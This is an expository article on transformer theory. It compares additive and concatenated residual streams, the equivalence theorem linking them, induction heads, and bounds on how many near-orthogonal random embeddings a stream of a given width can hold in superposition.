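# Near-orthogonal random embeddings as an approximate substitute for concatenated residual streams in transformers

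## What is the difference between adding and concatenating signals in a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, and holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them. Theorists often study a variant that instead concatenates each result onto the end of the vector, so that the vector grows longer and every result has its own coordinates. This variant is much easier to analyse, but in a real language model its vectors would be too long to be practical. The analysis therefore applies to ordinary transformers only to the extent that adding resembles concatenating.

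### Tokens, embeddings and attention heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is to use a one-hot vector. If the vocabulary has S tokens, token number 3 becomes a list of S coordinates with a 1 in third place and a 0 everywhere else. Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is 0. Any two different one-hot vectors are orthogonal, so they can't be confused with each other, but each needs as many coordinates as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

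A transformer shortens them. It multiplies the one-hot vector by a learned matrix with d rows and S columns, which amounts to looking up one column, and this column is the token's embedding. The number d is the width of the model; Vaswani and colleagues used 512. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the model also has a positional embedding for each place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues gave the positional vectors the same width as the token vectors so that the model could sum the two. The vector that enters the first layer at position i is then

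xᵢ = (embedding of the token at i) + (embedding of position i),

which means that the model has mixed two kinds of information before any layer has run.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Position i's score for position j is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. In a language model, a mask sets the weights of later positions to 0. The head's output at i is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix that brings it back to width d. When one score is far above the rest, the average is nearly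 a copy of one value, and researchers say that i "attends to" that position.

Queries and keys affect attention only through their inner product, so a single attention matrix A can replace the separate query and key matrices. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write the score as xᵢᵀ A xⱼ, up to scaling. The entry of A in row r and column c sets how much the product of coordinate r at position i and coordinate c at position j contributes to the score. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues leave MLPs out of most of their analysis, and much of the later theory also omits them.

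### The stream as a running sum

After each layer, the transformer adds the layer's output to the vector that the layer started from. Elhage and colleagues call the vector at each position the residual stream, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the consequence in one line: the final vector is the initial embedding plus the contributions of all the layers,

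h = x + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L.

Each vector in such a sum is called a signal, and a fixed-width stream that adds signals together is called an additive stream.

Signals pile up quickly even in a small model. Take two layers with one head each, and let position i hold token a. In the first layer, the head at i attends to position j, which holds token b. The stream at i becomes

e_a + p_i + W₁(e_b + p_j),

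where e and p are token and positional embeddings and W₁ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. In the second layer the head at i attends to some other position, which by then holds four signals of its own, and adds all four after multiplying them by a matrix W₂. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) counts the result: eight embedding terms, four for tokens and four for positions, in one vector.

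Every coordinate of that vector is now a sum of eight numbers, and a total of 0.7 does not determine what they were. Someone who knew the signals' directions could still separate them, but the architecture does not fix those directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The design therefore gives no individual coordinate a meaning. In trained models, individual coordinates do turn out to be special to some degree, although they are still not labelled by signal. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes their special status to Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights during training.

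The stream also has to carry the outputs of far more neurons than it has coordinates. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many.

### The stream as a row of separate blocks

In ordinary transformers, different heads may write to the same directions, which makes the flow of information hard to trace. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed their transformers to prevent this overlap so that they could convert the trained models into readable Python code. Their stream is a row of named variables (the token, the position, the output of the first head and so on), each in its own block of coordinates. A layer with a single head h turns the stream x into [x; h(x)], the old vector followed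 by the new output. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), a later study of these models, divides the variables into categorical ones, which can identify a token, and numerical ones, which can store its count.

Friedman and colleagues note that appending an output to the residual stream is the same as padding both vectors with zeros and adding them. Concatenation is therefore addition of signals that occupy separate coordinates.

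Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, formalized the concatenated stream as the disentangled transformer. Its input at each position is the one-hot vector of the token followed by the one-hot vector of the position, with no learned embeddings. Each head has one attention matrix and no value matrix, so its output is a weighted average of whole stream vectors from other positions. Each layer appends the outputs of all its heads to the stream. The model has no MLPs. A final matrix W_O maps the last stream to the model's output and also replaces the missing value matrices. Nichani and colleagues prove that this model is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer if its width can grow with depth.

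Researchers still use this definition with small changes. For example, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) replaces the one-hot positions with learned terms that depend on the distance between two tokens.

### What the blocks make visible

Nichani and colleagues trained a disentangled transformer with S = 10 tokens, T = 20 positions and two layers of one head each. Each sequence has its own random rule for how the token at each even position depends on the token just before it. The model has to infer from the sequence what follows the last token.

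The stream starts with 30 coordinates, 10 for the token and 20 for the position. The first head appends 30 more. Coordinates 31 to 40 hold the token it fetched, and coordinates 41 to 60 hold that token's position. The second head copies one of these 60-coordinate vectors, or averages several, and appends the result as coordinates 61 to 120.

After training, almost all the weights were small, and the large ones formed one block in each of the three matrices. In the first attention matrix, a 20 × 20 block paired positions with positions and matched the map of which position depends on which. In the second, a 10 × 10 block paired a position's own token with the token the first head had fetched from elsewhere. This block was close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so it raised the score exactly when the two tokens were equal. In W_O, the large weights were at coordinates 61 to 70, which hold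 the token part of the second head's output, and they passed that token to the final output.

We can trace a prediction through these blocks by hand. Suppose a sequence has token 3 at position 5, token 7 at position 6, and another token 3 at the end.

1. The stream at position 6 begins with a 1 at coordinate 7 (its token) and a 1 at coordinate 16 (its position).
2. The first head at position 6 attends to position 5 and appends a 1 at coordinate 33 (token 3) and a 1 at coordinate 45 (position 5).
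3. The last position has a 1 at coordinate 3. The second attention matrix pairs coordinate 3 with coordinate 33, so position 6 gets a high score.
4. The second head copies the vector of position 6 into coordinates 61 to 120. Token 7 arrives at coordinate 67, and W_O turns it into a high output for token 7.

This is an induction head, a two-layer attention mechanism that predicts b after a if "a b" appeared earlier. In an additive stream, the same computation would operate on sums of signals, and no matrix entry would show it directly.

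Separate blocks help with proofs as well as with reading. Nichani and colleagues set all but two attention blocks to zero and followed those two through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that reduces a model's error. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) fixes no blocks in advance. Its two-layer concatenated model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of an input item, and the paper proves that training moves these weights within a space of only 19 dimensions, whatever D is. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the whole data distribution and that rotating the inputs leaves this distribution unchanged. Under these conditions each block is either zero or a combination of at most two fixed matrices, so 19 numbers describe all the blocks. In the paper's experiments, only three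 of these numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head.

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) use the blocks to design a model by hand for sequences in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. In the first layer, k heads each copy one earlier token, so the stream contains the current token, followed by the token one step back, the token two steps back, and so on. The second attention matrix then needs only k non-zero blocks, each a number β times the identity. Each β sets how much a match at one position in the context counts.

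Additive weights can still be read. Muşat and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, with 32 tokens and 32 positions, and multiplied its weight matrices by the model's own embeddings. Each entry of the resulting matrix is the score between two signals, such as position 4 and position 5. The matrix showed the same kind of block pattern as in a disentangled transformer, with some noise. This translation requires a list of every signal that the stream can hold and of the matrices that each has passed through. The list is short for a model with two heads. A concatenated stream needs no separate list because its coordinates already identify the signals.

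### What the blocks cost

A head in the disentangled transformer copies the entire stream of other positions, including everything that earlier layers appended there. A layer with m heads therefore multiplies the width by 1 + m. Nichani and colleagues state the rule as

d₀ = S + T,  dₗ = (1 + mₗ) × dₗ₋₁,

and D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, adopt it unchanged. With one head per layer the width doubles each time. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), where the input describes a graph of n nodes, it is 2ˡ⁺¹ × n after l layers.

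Doubling the width is harmless in the small model above, but the same rule would make a language model impractically wide. The model-hosting company Hugging Face lists the default sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions, 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. Even if we ignore GPT-2's MLPs, the rule multiplies the width by 13 at every layer.

| | Small model (S = 10, T = 20, one head per layer) | GPT-2 sizes (12 heads per layer) |
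|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 | 51,281 |
| After layer 1 | 60 | 666,653 |
| After layer 2 | 120 | 8,666,489 |
| After layer 12 | – | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Width of the actual additive stream | – | 768 |

The last layer would need more than a quintillion coordinates for each token, over a thousand trillion times what GPT-2 has.

Part of this excess comes from the definition, because the doubling rule reserves coordinates for every signal that could arise, whether or not the model uses it. In the transformers of Friedman and colleagues, each head picks out one variable and writes one variable, so the width grows only in proportion to the number of heads. With L layers of H heads and variables with k possible values, the width is (2 + L × H) × k. At GPT-2's sizes, with k equal to the vocabulary size, that is about 7.3 million coordinates. The trained example also suggests that many reserved coordinates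 are unnecessary, since its output matrix used 10 of the 120 available.

Even the economical version is almost ten thousand times too wide, and better bookkeeping cannot fully close the gap. A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, while GPT-2's vocabulary alone has 50,257 tokens, so a real additive stream cannot give every possible signal a direction orthogonal to all the others. It might manage with almost orthogonal directions, since random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to one another. Muşat and colleagues use this idea to justify their concatenated model, stating in one sentence, without proof, that it is equivalent to a very wide stream in which all activations are almost orthogonal. GPT-2's stream is far narrower than 10¹⁸ coordinates, which leaves open whether a sum of fixed width can do nearly the same job as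 the concatenation.

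## When does adding lose nothing compared with concatenating?

Adding and concatenating are already equivalent within a single attention layer. Programmers usually implement a multi-head layer by concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one output matrix. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) explains why this equals a sum. If we cut the output matrix into one slice per head, the product is the sum of each head's output times its own slice. The sum is therefore a fixed matrix times the concatenation, or a linear image of it. Nichani and colleagues proved that the same relation holds for the whole residual stream across all layers.

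### From the sum to the concatenation

They prove in the first half of Theorem 3 that for any attention-only transformer with an additive stream, whatever its width d, there is a disentangled transformer with the same depth and number of heads that gives exactly the same output on every input sequence.

The proof follows a matrix Z from layer to layer. Let h be the additive stream at some position and h̃ the concatenated stream at the same position. The claim is that

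h = Z h̃

at every position and after every layer. (Nichani and colleagues stack the positions as rows, so they write h = h̃Zᵀ.) Each coordinate of h̃ records how much of one possible signal is present, and the matching column of Z is the vector that the additive model uses for that signal. With one head per layer, the argument runs as follows.

1. At the input, h̃ is a one-hot token followed by a one-hot position. The columns of Z are the token embeddings followed by the positional embeddings, so Z h̃ picks out one of each and adds them.
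2. Suppose h = Z h̃ holds before some layer. The additive head scores positions i and j by hᵢᵀ A hⱼ, which equals h̃ᵢᵀ (ZᵀAZ) h̃ⱼ. If we give the disentangled head the attention matrix ZᵀAZ, it computes the same scores and therefore the same attention weights.
3. The additive head averages the vectors h with these weights, multiplies by its matrix W and adds the result to the stream. The disentangled head appends the average of the vectors h̃. The relation still holds after the layer, with the wider matrix Z′ = [Z, WZ].
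4. After the last layer, the disentangled model uses W_O Z as its output matrix, where W_O is the additive model's output matrix.

(Where the paper defines the new attention matrix for the general case, it prints the value matrix in place of the key matrix. The derivation that follows uses the right one.)

In the small model with 10 tokens, 20 positions and two layers, Z has 120 columns. The first 30 are the embeddings, the next 30 are the same embeddings multiplied by W₁, and the last 60 are all of these multiplied by W₂. The sum of eight embedding terms in the earlier example is Z h̃, where eight of the 120 coordinates of h̃ are 1 and the rest are 0. The number of columns does not depend on d, so additive streams of width 8 and width 8,000 both have a counterpart with 120 coordinates.

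### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem covers attention only. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the whole sum, so its output is generally not a linear function of h̃. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) extends the first half of the theorem to models with MLPs. It translates a transformer into a program that keeps the signals in separate variables. Each MLP's output becomes a new variable, computed as an arbitrary function of the earlier ones, so the residual stream remains a linear combination of variables at every layer.

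Normalization is harder to accommodate. Before each layer, GPT-2 and similar models subtract the mean of the stream's coordinates and divide by their standard deviation. When signals are added, that standard deviation depends on how they overlap, which doesn't happen when they are concatenated in separate blocks. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed linear map can replace each normalization. In small models they trained on nested brackets, the assumption held for maximum nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3.

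The exact translation can also be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model with four heads became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer became one of 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then pruned whatever had little effect on the output, leaving three lines in both cases. They accept a pruned program if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

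The theorem also doesn't preserve the number of parameters. At GPT-2's sizes, a head's attention matrix has 768², or about 590,000, entries, while its counterpart in the first layer of the disentangled model has 51,281², or about 2.6 billion. A and the embeddings together determine all the counterpart's entries, whereas each entry can change independently in a disentangled transformer trained from scratch. The two forms can therefore compute the same function but develop differently during training.

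### From the concatenation back to the sum

By the second half of the theorem, any disentangled transformer can be converted into an additive one that computes the same function. Unlike the first half, this requires a minimum width: the additive stream must be as wide as the concatenated stream is after its last layer. The proof uses the zero-padding described earlier to reserve a block of coordinates for every signal in advance, and each head's value matrix moves the head's output into an empty block.

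The first half shows that every additive transformer has a disentangled counterpart, so if no disentangled transformer of a given depth can solve a problem, no additive one can either. Carrying a construction over from a disentangled transformer to an additive one requires the second half, so it works only at the full width.

Later papers often drop this condition. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) analyses a two-layer disentangled transformer and cites the equivalence as a reason this choice "entails no loss of generality". Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, write that the disentangled form has the same representational power as the standard one, which is true if the standard one can be arbitrarily wide. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* is more careful. It calls the disentangled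 model a "reasonable proxy" and cites only the direction of the equivalence that converts a sum into a concatenation.

The proof cannot simply be reversed, because an additive stream limits the rank of its attention matrices. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows in it, and rows are linearly independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Every attention matrix in the first half has the form ZᵀAZ, so its rank is at most d. In a disentangled transformer, the attention matrix can be any matrix. For example, the trained induction head compared tokens through a near-identity 10 × 10 block, which has rank 10. An additive stream with fewer than 10 coordinates cannot reproduce an identity block of that size exactly. For the same reason, GPT-2's stream cannot reproduce an exact equality test over its whole vocabulary.

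The idea that near-orthogonal vectors can replace separate blocks concerns this second half. The vectors would need much less width than the theorem guarantees, but the equality would be only approximate.

### Reserving blocks in a stream of fixed width

A particular computation often needs less than the guaranteed width. Besides the trained model, Nichani and colleagues describe a hand-built version of the induction head whose weights are zero outside the three important blocks. An additive transformer can copy it exactly with 50 coordinates instead of 120: 10 for the token, 20 for the position, and 10 for each of the two tokens that the first and second heads fetch. It needs fewer coordinates because its value matrices can select the token part of a vector and drop the rest, while a disentangled head always copies everything.

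Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, use this kind of layout in a two-layer transformer, designed by hand, that searches a graph. The prompt lists the graph's connections, each as a source node, a target node and a marker, and then names a starting node. The model must decide which of two candidate nodes can be reached from there. Its stream has four regions, called content, first buffer, second buffer and position, with a total width of

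d = 3 × d_TE + d_PE,

where d_TE is the size of the first three regions and d_PE that of the last. Token embeddings are non-zero only in the content region, so the buffers start out empty. At each marker, one head in the first layer copies the source node into the first buffer and another copies the target node into the second.

The second layer uses the buffers to extend the search. The model keeps its progress in a continuous thought, an output vector that it feeds back as its next input without turning it into a token. The second layer compares the thought with the source node in each marker's first buffer. Where they match, it adds the target node from the second buffer to the thought. After c steps, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps of the start, scaled to length 1.

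This design separates some signals and adds others. The source and target have their own regions because the model must not confuse them, while the embeddings of the nodes reached so far are added in one shared region. Those nodes remain readable because Zhu and colleagues make the token embeddings orthonormal (orthogonal to one another and of length 1), so the inner product of the thought with a node's embedding is positive if the search has reached the node and 0 if it has not.

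The width no longer grows with depth, but it still grows with the vocabulary, because the token embeddings are exactly orthogonal. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the three token regions would take up 150,771 coordinates. Zhu and colleagues say that in practice the regions could share a smaller space in which their directions are almost orthogonal, but they do not work out how small.

### How overlapping vectors affect what can be read

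How well a sum can replace separate blocks depends on the inner products between the columns of Z. The Gram matrix G = ZᵀZ collects them: the entry in row r and column c is the inner product of columns r and c, and the diagonal holds their squared lengths. The simplest way to find out how much of signal r is in the stream is to take the inner product of h with column r. Doing this for every column at once gives

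Zᵀh = ZᵀZ h̃ = G h̃.

These read-outs equal the true amounts h̃ for every possible h̃ if and only if G is the identity matrix. Two or three vectors in the plane are enough to illustrate this.

Adding loses nothing when the columns are orthonormal. For example, if two signals have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the stream contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second, the sum is (0.4, 2.2). Neither coordinate equals 2 or 1, but the sum's inner products with the two vectors are 2 and 1. G is the identity, and the stream is a rotated version of the concatenation (2, 1).

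Now suppose the columns are independent but not orthogonal, such as (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 0.8. With the same amounts, 2 and 1, the stream is (2.8, 0.6) and the read-outs are 2.8 and 2.6. The read-outs are wrong because of interference, meaning that each signal leaks into the other's read-out. G has an inverse, so multiplying the read-outs by it removes the interference completely and gives back 2 and 1. The same correction can be built into the test vectors, since testing the stream against (1, −4/3) gives 2 and testing it against (0, 5/3) gives 1.

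The corrected test vectors have length 5/3, so they can multiply a small error in the stream, such as a rounding error, by 5/3. If the inner product of the two signal vectors were 0.99, the length and the factor would both be 7.1. Linearly independent signal vectors are enough for exact recovery, but orthogonal ones also keep it from amplifying errors.

Random vectors are almost always linearly independent when there are at least as many coordinates as vectors. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) give an attention-only transformer random weights and freeze them. They prove that, with probability 1, this one model can compute exactly the same function as any attention-only transformer of a certain size, given a suitable input embedding. The proof requires certain matrices to be nondegenerate, but it doesn't require any vectors to be orthogonal.

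The width it requires grows with the number of routes through the heads, which is Hᴸ for L layers of H heads. A residual connection counts as an extra head and makes this (H + 1)ᴸ, the same factor by which the concatenated stream grows. Liu and colleagues also show that any such model needs at least H^(L/2) coordinates if it works by reproducing the target's attention patterns. For 12 layers of 12 heads, that is about 3 million. A single trained model's task is easier, since it computes only one function rather than imitating every possible target.

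Noise is also a concern here because finding the right embedding means solving a system of linear equations. Liu and colleagues point out that a random system is certain to have a solution but may amplify rounding errors. Training is also difficult. They tested a frozen random model with three layers of two heads on a task that chains two induction steps, using the width their theorem requires, 1,024 coordinates for a vocabulary of 30. When they trained only the embedding and the output matrix, the model reached 30.5% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and they attribute the shortfall to optimization. Adding residual connections and layer normalization raised accuracy to 85.7%, although their proof does not cover normalization.

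**More columns than coordinates.** Three vectors in a plane cannot be linearly independent. For example, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise inner products of −0.5 and sum to zero. A stream that contains all three in equal amounts is therefore identical to an empty one, and no read-out, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them.

The stream is still useful if few signals are present at once. Suppose we know that it contains exactly one of the three, in the amount 1. The read-outs are then 1 for that signal and −0.5 for each of the other two, which should be 0. The largest read-out still identifies the right signal. GPT-2 is in this third situation from the start, since it has far more tokens than coordinates. Its read-outs cannot all be exact, and the size of their errors depends on how small the off-diagonal entries of G can be.

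## How do random vectors keep summed signals apart?

Random vectors keep the off-diagonal entries of G small without having to be designed for it. Two vectors are near-orthogonal if their inner product is small compared with their squared lengths, and in high dimensions almost any two random vectors of similar length are near-orthogonal. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) based their account of the residual stream in *Birth of a Transformer* on this fact. They trained a small two-layer transformer with embeddings frozen at their random initial values while other weights changed, and they listed the basic properties of such vectors in an appendix.

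### Lengths, inner products and remapping

Let u be a vector with d coordinates, each an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1/d each, so it averages 1. The standard deviation of the squared length is √(2/d), which is about 0.05 at GPT-2's width of 768.

The inner product of u with a second vector v, drawn in the same way, is a sum of d products, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1/d², so the sum has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. When d is large, the sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. A typical inner product has magnitude about 0.09 at width 128 and 0.036 at width 768. In two dimensions it would be about 0.7, so the small examples above needed hand-picked vectors.

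The signals that heads write are not fresh random draws, because each is a matrix W times embeddings that may already be in the sum. Suppose the entries of W are also independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Each coordinate of Wu is then the inner product of u with one row of W, which is a Gaussian with variance |u|²/d, or about 1/d. For a given u, the vector Wu is therefore just another random Gaussian vector. Its length is close to 1, and its inner product with u, or with any other unit vector chosen independently of W, is of order 1/√d. Bietti and colleagues call this operation remapping. (Their derivation counts the off-diagonal terms of the variance as d(d−1)/2 when there are d(d−1), which halves the result but leaves it of order 1/d.)

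Remapping gives each head its own copy of the vocabulary. In the small two-layer model, 90 of the 120 columns of Z are remapped copies of the 30 embeddings. If W₁ and W₂ are random and independent, all 120 columns are nearly orthogonal, so the vectors for "token 3 is here" and "the first head fetched token 3" point in different directions even though both come from the same embedding.

Each multiplication changes a vector's squared length by about 5% at width 768, and after twelve multiplications the typical deviation is about 18%. A random orthogonal matrix would avoid this drift because it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

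These properties hold for any transformer with this initialization. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, they still hold for the first layer during training, because the embeddings and that layer's value and output matrices are frozen. A trained value matrix may not have these properties.

### How many vectors fit in a given width

Some pairs of vectors can be far from orthogonal even when a typical pair is nearly orthogonal. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens form about 1.26 billion pairs, and the largest of that many random inner products will be far above the typical size of 0.036.

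Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) bound the overlap between the least orthogonal pair of vectors in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*. They use vectors whose coordinates are +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every vector has length 1. For N such vectors and a tolerance γ, the proof has three steps.

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of bounded, independent terms can stray from its mean. For a single pair, it shows that the inner product reaches γ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dγ²/4).
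2. There are fewer than N² pairs, so the probability that at least one of them reaches γ is at most 2N² exp(−dγ²/4).
3. At d = (8/γ²) ln(2N), this bound equals 1/2. At least half of all random draws then keep every inner product below γ.

The width is of order (log N)/γ². Squaring the number of vectors roughly doubles it, while halving the tolerance quadruples it.

For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and γ = 1/4, the formula gives 1,474 coordinates, about twice GPT-2's width of 768. But the formula's constant is larger than necessary. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) apply the same inequality with a sharper exponent, which lowers the requirement to 715. GPT-2's stream is therefore wide enough for 50,257 directions with no inner product above 1/4.

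Once the allowed overlap γ falls below about 0.03, the random construction needs more coordinates than one-hot vectors, even with the sharper constant.

Bhattamishra and colleagues use their vectors to build a one-layer transformer that looks up the token at a requested position. A request for position p produces a query whose inner product is at least 3/4 with the positional vector of p and at most 1/4 with every other positional vector. The attention matrix multiplies these scores by a factor η. If η is greater than 2 ln(3N), where N is the number of positions, the softmax gives position p more than 3/4 of the weight despite the approximate match, and a small network can recover the token from the resulting average.

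The saving over one-hot position vectors grows with sequence length. By the formula above, 1,024 positions need 976 coordinates instead of 1,024, but a million positions need only 1,857 instead of a million. The construction uses near-orthogonality to make a block smaller, but it still keeps the token, the requested index and the position in separate blocks rather than adding them together.

Carefully chosen vectors might do better than random ones, but not by much. In *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, Alon (2009) proves lower bounds on the rank of matrices whose diagonal entries are much larger than the others. The Gram matrix of nearly orthogonal vectors in d dimensions is one of these matrices, and its rank is at most d, so the bounds limit how many such vectors can fit.

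One of the bounds takes only a few lines. The Gram matrix of N unit vectors has N ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them are non-zero, so the sum of their squares is at least N²/d. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. If no off-diagonal entry exceeds ε in absolute value, it follows that

ε² ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1)),

which engineers know as the first Welch bound. For 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions, ε must be at least 0.0358. The argument in fact bounds the root-mean-square overlap as well as the largest one, and random vectors have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0361. A cleverer design could reduce the worst overlaps among them but has almost no room to reduce the average.

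The Welch bound does not contain log N, so it leaves open whether the logarithm in the packing result is necessary. Alon shows that it nearly is. He raises every entry of the matrix to some power, which leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged, shrinks the rest and increases the rank by a limited amount, and then applies the simpler bound. For ε between 1/√N and 1/2, the result is

d ≥ c log N / (ε² log(1/ε))

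for some constant c. This matches the random construction except for the factor log(1/ε), so random vectors are close to the best possible packing.

Random vectors succeed partly because the target is simple, with every inner product near 0. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, use Alon's bound to show that other targets can be much harder to meet. Suppose a table prescribes the inner products of certain pairs, and some set of vectors in d dimensions matches it exactly. Finding vectors that match the table to within ε is then NP-hard for ε up to 1/7 and large d, even if the vectors may have more than d coordinates by a factor of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)). This is a worst-case result, but it means there is no general method as fast as a random draw for finding embeddings that overlap by prescribed amounts.

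### Adding k signals

A stream in superposition holds k unit signals as a single vector h, their sum. The read-out for a candidate signal is the inner product of h with the candidate's embedding. If the candidate is absent, the read-out is the sum of k inner products, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. These errors are independent and partly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(k/d) rather than k/√d. If the candidate is present, its inner product with itself contributes 1, and the other k − 1 signals add noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d).

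The model usually has to compare many candidates, such as every token in the vocabulary. The probability that a Gaussian exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as exp(−t²/2), so among N candidates the largest is at about t = √(2 ln N). The largest read-out of an absent candidate is therefore about

√(2k ln N / d).

This has to stay well below 1, so d must grow in proportion to k log N.

Bietti and colleagues use 65 characters as tokens. If the stream has width 128 and holds one token embedding and one positional embedding (k = 2), the largest reading for an absent candidate is about √(4 × 4.17 / 128) = 0.36, well below 1.

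GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions and sums 26 signals, which are two embeddings plus one attention output and one MLP output from each of the 12 layers. If each signal had length 1, then with ln N = 10.8, the largest readout for an absent candidate would be about √(52 × 10.8 / 768) = 0.86. The readouts for present signals would be 1 give or take 0.18, so the two groups overlap.

An older theory can be used to calculate how often this causes a mistake. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) analyses the same sum in vector symbolic architectures, a family of models that represent symbols as long random vectors. In this literature, adding vectors is called "bundling" and interference is called "cross-talk".

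The network that Frady and colleagues study reads a sequence of symbols. At every step it multiplies its state by a fixed orthogonal matrix and adds the new symbol's vector, so the vector of a symbol from five steps ago has been multiplied by the matrix five times. The network identifies that symbol by multiplying each of the N candidate vectors by the matrix five times and picking the one with the largest dot product with the current state. The corresponding problem in a transformer is identifying which token a particular head wrote.

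The accuracy depends on the ratio s = √(d/k), the distance between present and absent read-outs measured in standard deviations of the noise. The correct candidate wins if all N − 1 others read lower, which happens with probability

∫ φ(x) Φ(x + s)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. In simulations with a 27-symbol alphabet, accuracy closely followed this curve at several widths. It also did so for vectors with Gaussian, ±1 and complex entries, since for large k the formula does not depend on how the coordinates are distributed.

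The table applies the integral to the two cases above, and to GPT-2 with each of its 144 heads counted as a separate signal.

| Case | Typical absent read-out, √(k/d) | Largest absent read-out, √(2k ln N / d) | Chance that the correct candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 128, N = 65, k = 2 | 0.125 | 0.36 | over 99.99% |
| d = 768, N = 50,257, k = 26 | 0.18 | 0.86 | about 88% |
| d = 768, N = 50,257, k = 158 | 0.45 | 2.11 | about 2.5% |

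With 26 signals, about three of them would lose to some absent token at any given moment. With 158, nearly all would.

For a small error probability δ, Frady and colleagues simplify the integral and solve it for the ratio of width to signals:

d ≈ 4k × [ln(N − 1) + ln(1/(2δ))].

The factor is 4 rather than 2 because the read-out of the correct candidate fluctuates too. At GPT-2's vocabulary size and an error of 1%, each signal takes up about 59 coordinates, or 51 with a sharper approximation. A stream of width 768 can therefore hold 13 to 15 unit signals at once.

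The width of a concatenated stream depends on how many signals are possible. Under this rule, the width depends on how many are present and only logarithmically on how many are possible, so random vectors save width when few of the possible signals are present. In the small two-layer model, 8 of 120 possible signals are present. By the simpler formula, telling one signal from the other 119 candidates with an error of 1% would take about 278 coordinates, more than the 120 that concatenation uses to keep all the signals exactly separate.

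Under the rule, the required width also grows with k, the number of signals present. If heads copy whole streams, as in the disentangled transformer, k grows by the same factor as the concatenated width. The additive stream can handle this growth only if its heads select a few signals and suppress the rest, or if the unwanted signals have small norms.

### Typical sets and worst cases

The rule d ∼ k log N describes a typical set of signals. Thomas and colleagues show that a guarantee for every possible set requires a much larger d. Let μ be the largest inner product between any two of N unit vectors. When up to k signals are summed, the readout is at least 1 − kμ for a present signal and at most kμ for an absent one. If μ is below 1/(2k), a threshold of 1/2 separates them correctly for every such set.

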